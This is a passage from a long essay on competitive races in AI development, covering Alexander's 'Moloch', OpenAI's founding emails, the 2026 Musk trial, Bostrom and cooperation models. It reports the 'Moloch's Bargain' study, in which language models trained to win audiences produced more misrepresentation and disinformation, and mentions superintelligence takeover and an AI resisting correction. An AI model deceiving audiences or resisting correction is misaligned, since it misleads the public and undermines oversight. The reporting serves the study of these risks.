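The need to satisfy customers and voters also limits the harm competition does. An Ethiopian coffee plantation has to grow coffee that Americans will buy and offer conditions that Ethiopians will accept. Alexander thought this protection was fragile. If the growers find a pesticide that raises yields but secretly makes customers ill, competition pushes them to use it. If someone invents a cheaper robot picker, the workers lose their bargaining power. Once machines do every job better and more cheaply, businesses have no reason to please most people, because they don't need them as workers and those people have no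 money to spend as customers. Similarly, better propaganda lets politicians win votes without governing well.

The final brake is coordination, by which Alexander meant an agreement plus a way to enforce it. Governments, guilds, religions and students who shun cheats all provide it. He considered it the only brake that might last. He also pointed out that enforcers need more power than the people they restrain, and that a superintelligence would have more power than everyone else combined.

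### The gardener

Alexander expected one of two endings unless people made an extraordinary effort to prevent them. In the one that worried Yudkowsky, people build a superintelligence with some arbitrary goal, such as making paper clips, and it destroys everything else to achieve that goal. The other comes from Hanson's work on emulated people, or "ems", which are software copies of human minds. Ems that can copy and edit themselves compete until they have deleted everything that does not help them win. Alexander thought consciousness might be the last thing to go, leaving a busy economy with nobody in it to benefit.

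He called the opposite of a trap a garden, a place where someone decides what should grow. A single well-run country could not keep its garden for long, because less scrupulous countries would outcompete it. He discussed monarchy, since a ruler who has already won does not need to sacrifice anything to win again, but he thought rule by one person risked producing a Stalin. Several readers objected that monarchs never stop competing, because they have to keep their generals and officials loyal.

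Alexander's proposed gardener was a superintelligence with human values. He expected an intelligence explosion to put such a machine so far ahead of everyone else that it would become a singleton. He wrote that humanity would be doomed if several such machines took off at once.

The plan therefore depends on a hard takeoff and on someone getting the machine's values right. If Hanson is right that progress will be gradual, the plan will not produce a gardener. The plan also makes it more valuable to finish first. A developer who trusts nobody else to build the gardener has high enmity in the terms of the 2013 model, and so has more reason to cut safety to win.

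### How this differs from the 2013 model

Alexander wrote about competition in general and a future economy of machines, but said very little about laboratories skimping on tests. His paper-clip ending results from builders not knowing how to control what they make, which could happen without any rivalry.

The two arguments also predict different amounts of damage. In the 2013 model, the contest ends when somebody wins, and teams usually keep some safety precautions. In Alexander's traps, the contest never ends and competitors who refuse a sacrifice die out or go bankrupt, so he expected the losses to continue until every value that could be traded away was gone. His argument applies best to a crowded market in which firms barely survive, and much less well to a few rich companies that can spend money on something other than winning.

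Writers on AI mostly took from Alexander a vocabulary for describing a harmful race without accusing anyone of wickedness. He granted that some capitalists are greedy, but insisted that his point about business concerned others, who face competition so intense that a kinder firm would go under. One reader who recommended his essay on the Effective Altruism Forum had learned from it that much of what is wrong with the world is "the fault of no one". On this view, replacing a reckless chief executive at an AI company would change little, and the remedy has to alter what all the companies stand to gain.

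### Replies to the essay

Stuart Armstrong, who had co-written the 2013 model, responded in *Moloch* (2014). He admired the essay and said that the Future of Humanity Institute might research the idea under a more respectable name. But he doubted that optimizing for one thing must destroy everything else. In his view, the outcome depends on whether winning requires one quality or several. Substance will disappear from politics if politicians can win on appearance alone, but some substance will survive if they need at least some of both to hold different groups of voters.

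Armstrong also thought that technology would give people better information. Customers who learn that their coffee is poisonous stop buying it, and journalists can easily report the story. This argument is strongest for harms that show up early and have an obvious cause. It is weaker for a dangerous AI that passes every test its developer runs. Armstrong also suggested that people might build em workers from parts of copied minds that are not conscious, with humans owning the businesses, so that a small amount of coordination could turn a nightmare into something much better.

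Another blogger answered Alexander example by example, arguing that he had assumed people were completely selfish and that 95% selfish would be more realistic. In one of Alexander's thought experiments, every citizen must take electric shocks for eight hours a day and kill anyone who refuses or objects. The blogger replied that if a citizen complained about the rule over dinner, relatives would not kill a family member. They would discover that they all agreed, and the talk would spread from one household to the next. The blogger also pointed out that real prisoners often cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, and that most dealings are repeated, which gives people a reason to behave well. Even fierce business rivals sometimes stop competing, as when Elon Musk's X.com and the company behind PayPal negotiated a 50–50 merger in March 2000, partly because both feared a financial crash.

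These cases are persuasive about families and pairs of companies, but a little altruism would not save the lake. Suppose each farmer values a neighbour's dollar at five cents. Running a filter is then worth about $51 to the farmer but costs $300. To run it willingly, the farmer would need to value a neighbour's dollar at about 30 cents or face a penalty from the neighbours. Altruism could matter far more where the harm is a worldwide catastrophe, because so many people would suffer, but only if the developer believes that its own restraint would make the catastrophe less likely.

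The same blogger questioned Alexander's habit of excusing everyone involved. Perhaps sweatshop owners do not care much about their workers. In that case, the bad conditions reflect what the owners want, and an agreement between them would change nothing. The same doubt applies to an AI company that blames its rivals for a hurried release. Testing that excuse would require knowing what the company would have done without rivals.

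Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer from the same online community, thought readers had drawn far too gloomy a conclusion. In *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019), he argued that they were treating the world as if it had perfect competition, in which many firms sell identical products, anyone can enter the market and everyone has full information. Real markets are rarely like that, so people can usually keep things they value without failing. He went through Alexander's list and argued that things had turned out well too consistently for luck alone to explain it. Growers do not keep poisoning the coffee, most communities get most people to contribute, and scientists have begun to fix their bad statistics. The United States has complained for years that its allies spend too little on their armies.

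Alexander had also said that life was good at present, so the two disagree mainly about why it is good and how long that will last. They are closer on AI than the title suggests. Mowshowitz explicitly exempted AGI from his optimism because he did not expect the ordinary defences to hold against such a powerful optimizer. His reply is more useful for the years before AGI. The leading developers are few, their products differ and entering the market is expensive, so a firm may have room to be careful if its leaders want to be.

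### How the word spread

In 2015, Alexander criticized a specific AI developer, the newly founded OpenAI. Meanwhile, "Moloch" became a general term. *Moloch*, an entry by Ruby and Ravid in the AI Alignment Forum's reference guide, defines it as the personification of forces that push competitors into choices that make sense individually but leave everyone worse off. The entry equates it with a bad Nash equilibrium and gives the example of scientists who spend ever more time on grant applications and end up with no more money in total. This definition is looser than Alexander's four steps, since the losers need not disappear and the damage can stop at any point.

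In 2023, the idea reached a larger audience through Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Much of his interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast was about the institute's open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and the podcast lists Alexander's essay among the works mentioned. Later that year, Tegmark called the contest to build more powerful AI "a race to the bottom" and said companies had not paused because competition was intense, according to The Decoder's article *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter" still thinks a pause is needed*.

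By November 2023, "Molochian" was also in use as an adjective. The Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Win-Win vs. Moloch, the many-headed monster that may consume us all* (2023), with the former poker player Liv Boeree, discussed "Molochian" situations and how to escape them. In *AI, Moloch, and the race to the bottom*, Mogi blamed "Molochian dynamics" for addictive social media, nuclear arsenals and the race towards dangerous AI. These problems have less in common than the shared label implies. Nuclear powers built their arsenals to deter one another, while social media companies compete for users' attention. A treaty with inspections might help control nuclear weapons but not addictive social media.

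### Moloch's Bargain

The essay offered thought experiments and historical examples. Eleven years later, *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reported an experiment on whether training language models to win over an audience makes them less honest. The two Stanford researchers used three tasks: selling electronic goods, campaigning for political candidates and posting about news stories. For each task, they used 1,024 real product descriptions, candidate biographies or news articles for training and another 1,024 for testing.

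The model wrote two messages about the same item. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated 20 members of the public with different biographies, each of whom commented on both messages and chose one. El and Zou then trained the first model on the message the majority preferred. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They applied both methods to two small models with downloadable weights, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which were instructed to stay truthful. GPT-4o then compared the messages with the source material and flagged harmful ones.

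The table gives the percentage of messages flagged before and after training with text feedback.

| Behaviour | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Campaign disinformation | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Disinformation in news posts | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
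| Encouraging unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

The rate rose in nine of the ten comparisons. In one example, the original model's message did not mention what a watch's case was made of, and the trained model's message added an unsupported claim that it was silicone. In another, the trained model changed the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Training also made the messages more popular. The trained Qwen beat the original version in 57.5% of contests over news posts, and the trained Llama beat its original version in 55.9% of those over sales messages. Qwen barely improved at sales, winning 50.5%.

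The paper's headline figures make the trade-off look neater than it was. El and Zou report that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, but those numbers come from different versions of Llama. The version with the 6.3-point gain had 5.7% more deception, and the one with 14.0% more deception gained 5.9 points. Their election figures also combine two models. Some of the percentages describe very few messages. Qwen's 39.6% rise in misrepresentation was an increase from about nine flagged sales pitches in 1,024 to about 13. In *Moloch's bargain* (2025), the linguist Mark Liberman traced the paper's title to Alexander and Ginsberg. One of his readers there mocked the "spurious precision" of a figure like 188.6%, the rise in Qwen's false news posts.

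A second simulated audience produced weaker results. When El and Zou described its members by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, training still made the messages more popular. On average, populism rose by 19.3% and misrepresentation by 18.0%, while campaign disinformation did not change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by 5.7%. So a model could become more persuasive without becoming worse on every measure. In a test, real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. That supports the claim about persuasion, but the test did not measure whether they would have noticed and rejected a lie.

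The experiment is good evidence that Alexander's third brake can fail. An audience that cannot check claims may reward false ones, and training will then favour them. The experiment is much weaker evidence about competition itself, because El and Zou had no comparison group with less competition. A monopolist that wanted to sell more would have reason to train its model the same way. No developer in the experiment chose between testing a system and releasing it early, so the results don't show whether AI companies cut safety because of their rivals.

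When the researchers tried to train GPT-4o-mini on the election task through OpenAI's paid service, OpenAI's safety checks rejected the job. The researchers found no comparable restriction on training models to sell products or attract attention on social media.

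## The argument for a well-meaning newcomer: why OpenAI was founded, and the reply that it would start a race

In the 2013 model, adding a competitor usually makes a race more dangerous. Two years later, OpenAI's founders decided that adding the right AI developer would make the world safer. Their private reasoning is unusually easy to follow because many of their emails became public through a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of the founders, filed against the company in 2024.

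### The plan to get there before Google

Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk on 25 May 2015 about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and that if it was going to happen anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a non-profit would hold the technology on the world's behalf and the staff would earn start-up-like pay if the project worked. Musk replied that evening that it was "probably worth a conversation". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces Altman's message.

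Altman's argument is incomplete. Even if nobody can prevent AI, people can still affect when it arrives and how carefully its builders work, and a new developer might make it arrive sooner and its builders less careful. Most of OpenAI's early critics objected to the plan on these grounds.

By 24 June Altman had a fuller plan. The project would try to create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, which he called "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". Safety would be "a first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology, and five people would decide how to use it for the good of the world when that was not obvious. He suggested himself, Musk, Bill Gates, and the technology billionaires Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Researchers could do well financially, but their reward would not depend on what they built, so they would have less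 personal reason to hurry. Musk agreed to all of it. In November Altman proposed another safeguard, a bylaw requiring the board's consent before anyone could release technology that might endanger humanity.

OpenAI launched as a non-profit on 11 December 2015 with $1 billion in pledges. Musk had pressed for that figure because $100 million would sound "hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending. In its launch statement, OpenAI (2015) argued that once human-level AI came within reach, the world would need a leading laboratory that put "a good outcome for all" ahead of its own interests.

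OpenAI's launch statement originally said that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced that text on the day of the launch, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words a day later. The copy now on OpenAI's website reads "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". It omits "safely", which was the only hint in that sentence that OpenAI might hold something back. Musk and Altman had exchanged drafts of the opening paragraphs three days before the launch, and neither draft mentioned safety.

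Musk and Altman explained their reasons for founding OpenAI to the journalist Steven Levy. Musk said it was probably better to have many AIs than a few. Altman argued that a large number of AIs would restrain an occasional bad actor, just as most humans are good and together can contain the bad ones. He said nothing could counteract a single AI that was a billion times more powerful than anything else. He also said OpenAI's work would be open source and usable by everyone.

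### What the founders were afraid of

DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014, worried Musk most. On 19 February 2016 he emailed colleagues that its chance of creating "a deep mind" was rising every year and would probably pass 10% within two or three years. Three days later he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that if it won, it would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy". He didn't complain in either email that DeepMind tested its systems badly or rushed them.

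In April 2016, Musk restated his reasons in reply to a journalist's question. He wrote that people should approach AI with caution and make sure that no one company or person controlled it, adding, "That is why we created OpenAI." Caution was one of his reasons, but he and Altman wrote far more about who would own the resulting AI.

The fear of a single owner soon extended to Musk himself. In September 2017, during negotiations over a for-profit company, fellow founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told him that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They reminded him that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They shared his worry that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, might create one, and saw no sense in building a company that would let Musk do the same.

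Musk gave a different emphasis in court in 2026, testifying that Larry Page, Google's co-founder, had not taken the risks of AI seriously and had called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk called this insult "the reason OpenAI exists". According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, he also recalled asking Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page replying that this would be fine as long as AI survived.

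That story is about safety, but Musk told it more than ten years later, while suing OpenAI, when he had an interest in presenting its founding as a safety mission. It also fits the emails, since it would be alarming for a man who didn't mind human extinction to control AGI. According to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*, Musk gave jurors both reasons: he was concerned about safety, and he did not want companies like Google to have sole control.

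Others put more weight on the profit motive. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Altman's May 2015 email under a heading that calls OpenAI's founding an attempt to solve "the problem of profit-driven AGI development". The launch statement, which promised research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", supports this reading, as does evidence from the trial. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Altman and Musk had agreed to build AI more safely and responsibly than the profit-driven companies run by Page, Sergey Brin and Mark Zuckerberg.

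OpenAI's founders wanted to prevent a monopoly by creating competition. Their reasons differ from the race-to-the-bottom argument, which requires rivals close enough to put pressure on one another. Musk testified that in 2015 Google had all the money, all the computers and all the talent. A company that far ahead has little competitive reason to cut back on safety, although its leaders may be careless or have bad values.

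DeepMind, their main rival, wasn't obviously careless either. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a book about the company, told Mounk in an interview that its co-founders Hassabis and Shane Legg had met at a lecture on safety.

### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

Scott Alexander replied six days after the launch in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), which opens with a parable. In the 1920s, some farsighted people fear that one nation will monopolize the atomic bomb. They invent a bomb that anyone can build from Model T parts and send the instructions to every household, although a small mistake in assembly will blow up a hemisphere. This prevents a monopoly, but everyone dies within a week.

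Alexander thought Levy's question about Dr. Evil missed the main danger. Dr. Evil is a villain who can make a superintelligence do what he wants, and Alexander would have been delighted to learn that anybody could do that. He instead imagined a race between two other people. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity, and she will test hers for as long as necessary. Dr. Amoral doesn't worry about this, wants to finish first, and wins any fair race by skipping years of tests.

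If the best researchers all joined Dr. Good, as was hoped, she would have an advantage in the race, but publishing would remove it. If she works out how to build a superintelligence and puts her findings online, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch his machine on at once while she is still testing hers, so the most careless person in the world determines how fast everyone moves.

Alexander accepted that openness would be valuable if AI improved slowly and people could easily control it, because sharing it widely would stop anyone from using a monopoly to dominate the rest. But a hard takeoff would leave too little time between the first useful AI and superintelligence for a balance among many AIs to form. And if control is difficult, a careful developer needs the testing time that publication takes away. As a reason to expect a hard takeoff, he noted that it took some twenty million years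 to get from cows to early humans with spears, but only tens of thousands more to get to nuclear weapons. As a reason to expect difficulty with control, he noted that Google Maps still sometimes sent drivers towards cliffs after years of work by excellent engineers, and that a superhuman AI might resist correction.

Alexander then asked how bad a monopoly would be. Microsoft had once seemed about to control computing, and Apple and Google overtook it. Governments break up or regulate companies that become too powerful. A company could escape government control only if its AI grew powerful extremely quickly, and in that case giving everyone the plans for the AI would be reckless. He thought that even Google secretly taking over the world would be much less terrible than human extinction.

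Alexander differs from the founders more in this last judgement than in any forecast about technology. In the terms of the 2013 model, he was arguing for low enmity towards a rival who builds a safe AI, while Musk's emails about DeepMind imply high enmity. People who believe that a single owner of AGI could rule everyone permanently have reason to accept considerable extra risk to prevent that, and Alexander's comparison with Microsoft Windows is unlikely to reassure them.

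Most of the essay is an argument against publishing, which would not apply to a newcomer that kept its work secret. Alexander did not think OpenAI had started the race. People in the field had given him the impression that several teams were already hurrying more than anyone had expected. He suggested that OpenAI might be "an act of desperation", a risky attempt by Dr. Good to get far enough ahead to do some safety research.

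### Sutskever's answer

On 2 January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the court record sent Musk the essay and warned him that open-sourcing AI might increase the danger to the world. Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman.

Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, summarized Alexander's case accurately. If there is a hard takeoff and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe one. Sutskever didn't dispute this, and wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Sharing was still the right policy for the time being, he added, "for recruitment purposes", and Musk answered, "Yup".

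This deals with Dr. Amoral's download, if OpenAI could recognize the right moment to stop publishing. But it weakens the public case for OpenAI. Three weeks earlier, Altman had told Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. A balance among many AIs also depends on many people having them. If a laboratory keeps its most powerful system to itself, the public has only its promise to share the benefits.

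OpenAI partly disclosed the change of policy. In March 2016 Brockman proposed telling Wired magazine that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. OpenAI also wrote on an early version of its mission page that it expected to create "formal processes for keeping technologies private when there are safety concerns", but neither statement mentioned recruitment.

### Bostrom on openness

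Bostrom examined the policy more thoroughly in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He separated the control problem, which is how to make an AI do what its designers intend, from the political problem, which is how to make sure that whoever controls it uses it for the common good. Openness could help with the political problem but make the control problem worse.

If everyone has the same algorithms, developers end up closer together, which Bostrom thought would deprive the leader of two options. The first is pausing to work on safety. If the leader needs six months to build and test a control method, and can start only once the rest of the AI works, a less careful rival close behind will take the lead in that time. The second is running a safe but inferior system. A developer with a large lead could run a safe AI a hundred times slower than an unsafe one and still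 stay ahead, at least for a while, but a developer with a small lead could not. Bostrom added that the more competitors there were, the harder it would be for all of them to avoid "a risk race to the bottom".

He also doubted that many AIs would keep one another in check. Fierce competition among modern humans did not protect the other human species that once lived alongside them. Openness might even make the AIs more alike, since developers would copy the same code and could all inherit the same flaw. If a balance among AIs proved useful, one developer could create them all and match their strength more precisely than competing developers would.

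Bostrom agreed with Musk that openness would make a small group less likely to capture the benefits of AI. But if algorithms were free, computing power would matter more, so influence would tend to go to those who were already wealthy. This was awkward for a non-profit trying to counterbalance Google. Andrej Karpathy, a founding OpenAI researcher who had moved to Tesla, raised the point privately with Musk in January 2018, warning that Google could quickly copy anything OpenAI published and use it at a far greater scale. If OpenAI kept publishing without being able to compete, he wrote, "you might in fact be making things worse".

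Bostrom still thought developers should share safety techniques and be open about their goals and how they governed themselves, since this would let outsiders find flaws and help rivals trust one another. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu already published much of their research, so OpenAI's policy of openness was less unusual than its name suggested. If everyone could count on sharing in the benefits of AI, they would have less reason to put speed before safety.

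The simplest version of the 2013 model allows a comparison between that last effect and the danger of close competition. In that version, the risk is 1 − µ/(en), where µ is the weight of skill, e is the teams' enmity and n is the number of teams. Free algorithms lower µ, and a believable promise to share lowers e. If openness halves both, the risk stays the same. If it halves only µ, from 2 to 1, the risk for three teams at full enmity doubles from 33% to 67%.

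The effect on rivals depends largely on whether they believe the promise to share. Bostrom noticed that a developer could get much of the short-term benefit of openness by starting open and closing later, as Sutskever had proposed in private. But a developer that keeps the right to close has not committed to sharing, so its rivals have no reason to race less.

### Hoffman on ending DeepMind's lead

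In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017), the blogger Ben Hoffman objected to OpenAI's existence as well as its publications. He argued that DeepMind had enjoyed a comfortable lead, so it could have stopped to check its work if it thought it was about to do something dangerous. Now that OpenAI was a credible close competitor, DeepMind could no longer count on having that time. Hoffman thought this made DeepMind more dangerous, however dangerous someone had considered it before.

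Hoffman described how two well-meaning laboratories could push each other to rush. One fears the other will release a dangerous superintelligence, so it skips some precautions to get there first. The other trusts itself more than its rival, so it notices and hurries too. Neither has to be Dr. Amoral for this to happen. Good intentions may even make it worse, because each side believes its own victory would save the world.

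Hoffman thought it more likely that neither laboratory was close to building superintelligence. In that case, he argued, OpenAI did harm by drawing money and attention away from people trying to make a future superintelligence safe. The Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder, had just given OpenAI its biggest grant ever, more than its recent grants to MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI combined. The grant also gave Open Philanthropy's director, Holden Karnofsky, a seat on OpenAI's board, which would take up his time. Hoffman admired several of OpenAI's researchers and acknowledged that they did real safety work, but he had met nobody who would defend the original plan as their own opinion.

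A hypothetical example shows where Hoffman and the founders disagree. Suppose DeepMind has a 70% chance of building AI safely if nobody is close behind, and 50% if it has to hurry. A more careful newcomer would have an 80% chance even in a race. If the newcomer wins half the time, the overall chance of a safe AI is 65%, which is lower than the 70% without a race. The newcomer improves the odds only if it wins more than two thirds of the time.

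Now suppose that a safe AI in Google's hands is worth only half as much as one in the newcomer's, because Google would keep too much power. The newcomer then improves matters if it wins more than about 18% of the time. Someone who fears a monopoly can therefore accept all of Hoffman's claims about haste and still think OpenAI was a good idea, while someone who mainly fears an accident would have to be very confident that OpenAI will win to think so.

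In January 2018 Musk told his colleagues that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google", and that December he put its chance of being relevant at "0%. Not 1%." If he was right, OpenAI had little chance of doing good by winning, but it was also too far behind to make DeepMind hurry. Safety would suffer most if a newcomer were strong enough to worry the leader but too weak to beat it. Musk's estimates are not neutral evidence, because he was arguing at the time that OpenAI needed drastic changes and that Tesla offered the only hope of challenging Google. Karpathy's figures gave him some support. Google had submitted 83 papers to a leading AI conference, compared with 20 to 30 from each of the top universities, and DeepMind's running costs in 2016 were about $250 million, excluding computing.

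The emails do show that the two laboratories competed for staff from the beginning. On launch day Altman warned that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI, and the next day OpenAI raised its founding researchers' salaries by $100,000. In February 2016 Musk asked for "a high sense of urgency" and a significant achievement within six to nine months. Brockman had hoped before the launch that OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral group and get people to talk about humanity winning instead of any one company, but that hope didn't last long. Competing over salaries is not the same as sacrificing safety, however, and Hoffman gave no example of a precaution that DeepMind had dropped because of OpenAI.

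### The split with Musk and the 2026 trial

By mid-2017 the founders thought AGI would require far more computing power than donations could buy. They discussed turning OpenAI into a company. Musk wanted initial control of it, though he expected his share of the power to shrink quickly. After Sutskever and Brockman objected in September, he stopped the talks and said he would no longer fund OpenAI unless they committed to staying. He left the board in February 2018.

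Witnesses testified about these events in federal court in Oakland in spring 2026. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a source of private wealth. He presented himself as an advocate of safety, while OpenAI replied that he had been happy with a for-profit company when he expected to control it, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Altman testified that the other founders thought no single person should control AGI, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Sutskever said that Musk's push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me", according to Fortune (2026). This testimony fits the 2017 emails. Both sides had wanted to prevent one person or company from controlling AGI, and they fell out over whether that rule applied to Musk.

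Joshua Achiam, who joined OpenAI as an intern in 2017 and was its "chief futurist" by the time of the trial, gave the testimony that bears most directly on racing. He described a 2018 staff meeting at which Musk explained his departure to 50 or 60 employees. According to Piedmont Exedra's report from the courtroom, Achiam recalled Musk saying that Tesla would speed up its own AI work and might recruit the same engineers. Musk was also unhappy with OpenAI's progress in overtaking DeepMind and wanted to move faster on his own.

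Several of the safety staff asked what would happen if Musk started a race to AGI. Achiam told Musk that such a race was unsafe because people knew too little about AGI to build it without first making sure it was safe. Achiam testified that Musk became defensive and called him a "jackass". At the next staff meeting, Achiam's colleagues gave him a small trophy with a golden donkey, inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety". The American Bazaar (2026) named two of the colleagues who presented it as David Luan and Dario Amodei, later a co-founder of the rival developer Anthropic.

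Musk denied calling anyone a jackass but conceded that he might have said something friendly like "don't be a jackass", according to notes Lopatto (2026) posted during the hearing. OpenAI did not put the trophy into evidence. Achiam was describing an argument from eight years earlier, and he agreed under questioning that his shares in OpenAI had been worth more than $10 million, so he had a reason to help the company.

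In the reported exchange, Musk wanted to go faster because he feared that DeepMind would reach AGI first, and Achiam replied that going faster was the danger. Alexander and Hoffman had made the same objection from outside OpenAI, and by 2018 its own employees were apparently making it to one of the founders.

The court ruled that Musk had sued too late, so it did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its founding purpose. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) had described the central fight as whether Altman or Musk could be trusted to put safety ahead of money and control, and the ruling did not settle that either.

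### The Charter's promise to stop competing

OpenAI first published its Charter, which gave its own answer to the race problem, in April 2018 (Willison, 2026), two months after Musk left the board. Musk replied "Sounds fine" to a draft that Altman sent him on 2 April.

In its Charter, OpenAI said it was worried that the last stage of AGI development might turn into "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but it gave an example of a likely trigger: a rival that was more likely than not to succeed within two years.

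This promise was a serious attempt to answer Hoffman's objection. A leader that knows its closest rival will drop out and help can slow down. The promise also addresses the danger that Stafford and colleagues later modelled, in which a developer that has fallen behind gambles on an unsafe system because it hates losing. OpenAI made the promise without asking any other laboratory to do the same.

But OpenAI did not say who would decide whether a rival was value-aligned or safety-conscious, or what evidence would count. The people with the strongest reasons to keep racing are also the most likely to think badly of the leader. In 2016 Musk had described DeepMind's philosophy as one mind ruling the world. A board that shared his opinion could have decided that DeepMind was not value-aligned and kept competing with it as it approached AGI, without breaking the promise.

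The trigger is vague as well. OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", but it did not say who would estimate a rival's chance of success or how they would learn enough about secret research to do so. It also did not say whether assistance meant sharing staff, computing power, money or only safety research, or what would happen if the leader refused help or two suitable projects were equally close. OpenAI did not promise to slow down if it was in the lead.

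Under the Charter, OpenAI planned to compete until a rival had roughly an even chance of reaching AGI within two years. OpenAI wrote that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocating good policy and safety would not be enough. Altman had made the same argument for a newcomer, that a laboratory needs to be near the front to influence what happens there. By the time OpenAI stopped competing, much of the haste that worried Hoffman could already have done its damage.

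In 2019, OpenAI created a company that could pay its first investors up to 100 times what they put in. Keeping its promise to stop and help a competitor would now cost those investors money. In the draft announcement that Altman sent Musk, OpenAI said it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organization even if that meant "reduced or zero payouts to investors". Investors also had to sign agreements that put the Charter ahead of their returns. *Planning for AGI and beyond* repeated the commitment to assist a competitor instead of racing it.

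The Charter's promise to step aside for a safer competitor was missing from the statement of principles that OpenAI published in April 2026. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, concluded that OpenAI would no longer do so. That goes slightly further than the statement itself, since Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, did not mention the Charter and so did not withdraw the promise. He wrote that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That would cover a joint pause, which the Charter did not mention, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to giving up its place in the race.

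## The argument that a careful leader can raise standards: cooperation and the "race to the top"

OpenAI's promise to step aside could bind only OpenAI. Other proposals aimed to keep rival developers careful while they competed. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference at Asilomar, in California, where participants agreed on 23 principles for AI. One, on race avoidance, was that teams should "actively cooperate to avoid corner cutting on safety standards". Conn (2017), in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, explained that teams are tempted to cut corners because the first to make a breakthrough gets the money, prestige and market power. But the principle gives a team no reason to believe that its rivals will cooperate too, and a careful team may lose if they don't.

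### When cooperation pays

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield looked for such reasons. All three listed OpenAI as their affiliation. Four years earlier, Brundage had complained that Bostrom did not explain how to achieve collaboration in a competitive market.

They compared AI with medicine. Drug companies also profit from reaching the market first, but they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. They thought the most likely explanation was that regulators, courts and customers have made unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them. AI companies face less of this pressure. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and no company can pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

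In the paper's terms, a company cooperates if it keeps its investment in safety at an acceptable level, and defects if it doesn't. Cooperating companies still compete on everything else. Let p be the chance, in one company's opinion, that its rival will cooperate. The company gets a if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it defects alone and d if both defect. It should cooperate when

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d

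Five things make this more likely:

- **High trust:** p is high, so each company expects the other to cooperate.
- **Shared upside:** a is high, so both do well if both are careful.
- **Low exposure:** b is not too bad, so a company that is careful alone loses little.
- **Low advantage:** c is low, so a company gains little by exploiting a careful rival.
- **Shared downside:** d is low, so both do badly if neither is careful.

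In the prisoner's dilemma between developers A and B at the start, where cutting corners brings a 30% chance of disaster, a is 5, b is 0, c is 7 and d is 3.5. No amount of trust makes cooperation the better choice, because a developer certain that its rival will be careful still gains 2 by cutting corners. If the chance of disaster is 60%, c falls to 4 and d to 2, and cooperation is better once p is above two thirds. A one-point change in any of the four payoffs then lowers the necessary trust to one half, whether a rises to 6, b rises to 1, c falls to 3 or d falls to 1.

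Appeals to good faith achieve nothing in the original game until someone changes the payoffs. Customers who pay more for safe products raise a and b. Fines and lawsuits lower c and d. Evidence of danger can do the same if companies believe it, as happens in the example when the risk rises from 30% to 60%.

Askell and colleagues recommended correcting mistaken beliefs about AI, doing safety research jointly, opening development to outside oversight and rewarding companies that meet higher standards. They also looked at what other industries had achieved. American nuclear operators inspect one another through an industry body, and observers generally rate that scheme above the chemical industry's Responsible Care. This may be because a government regulator can punish nuclear operators that ignore the inspectors.

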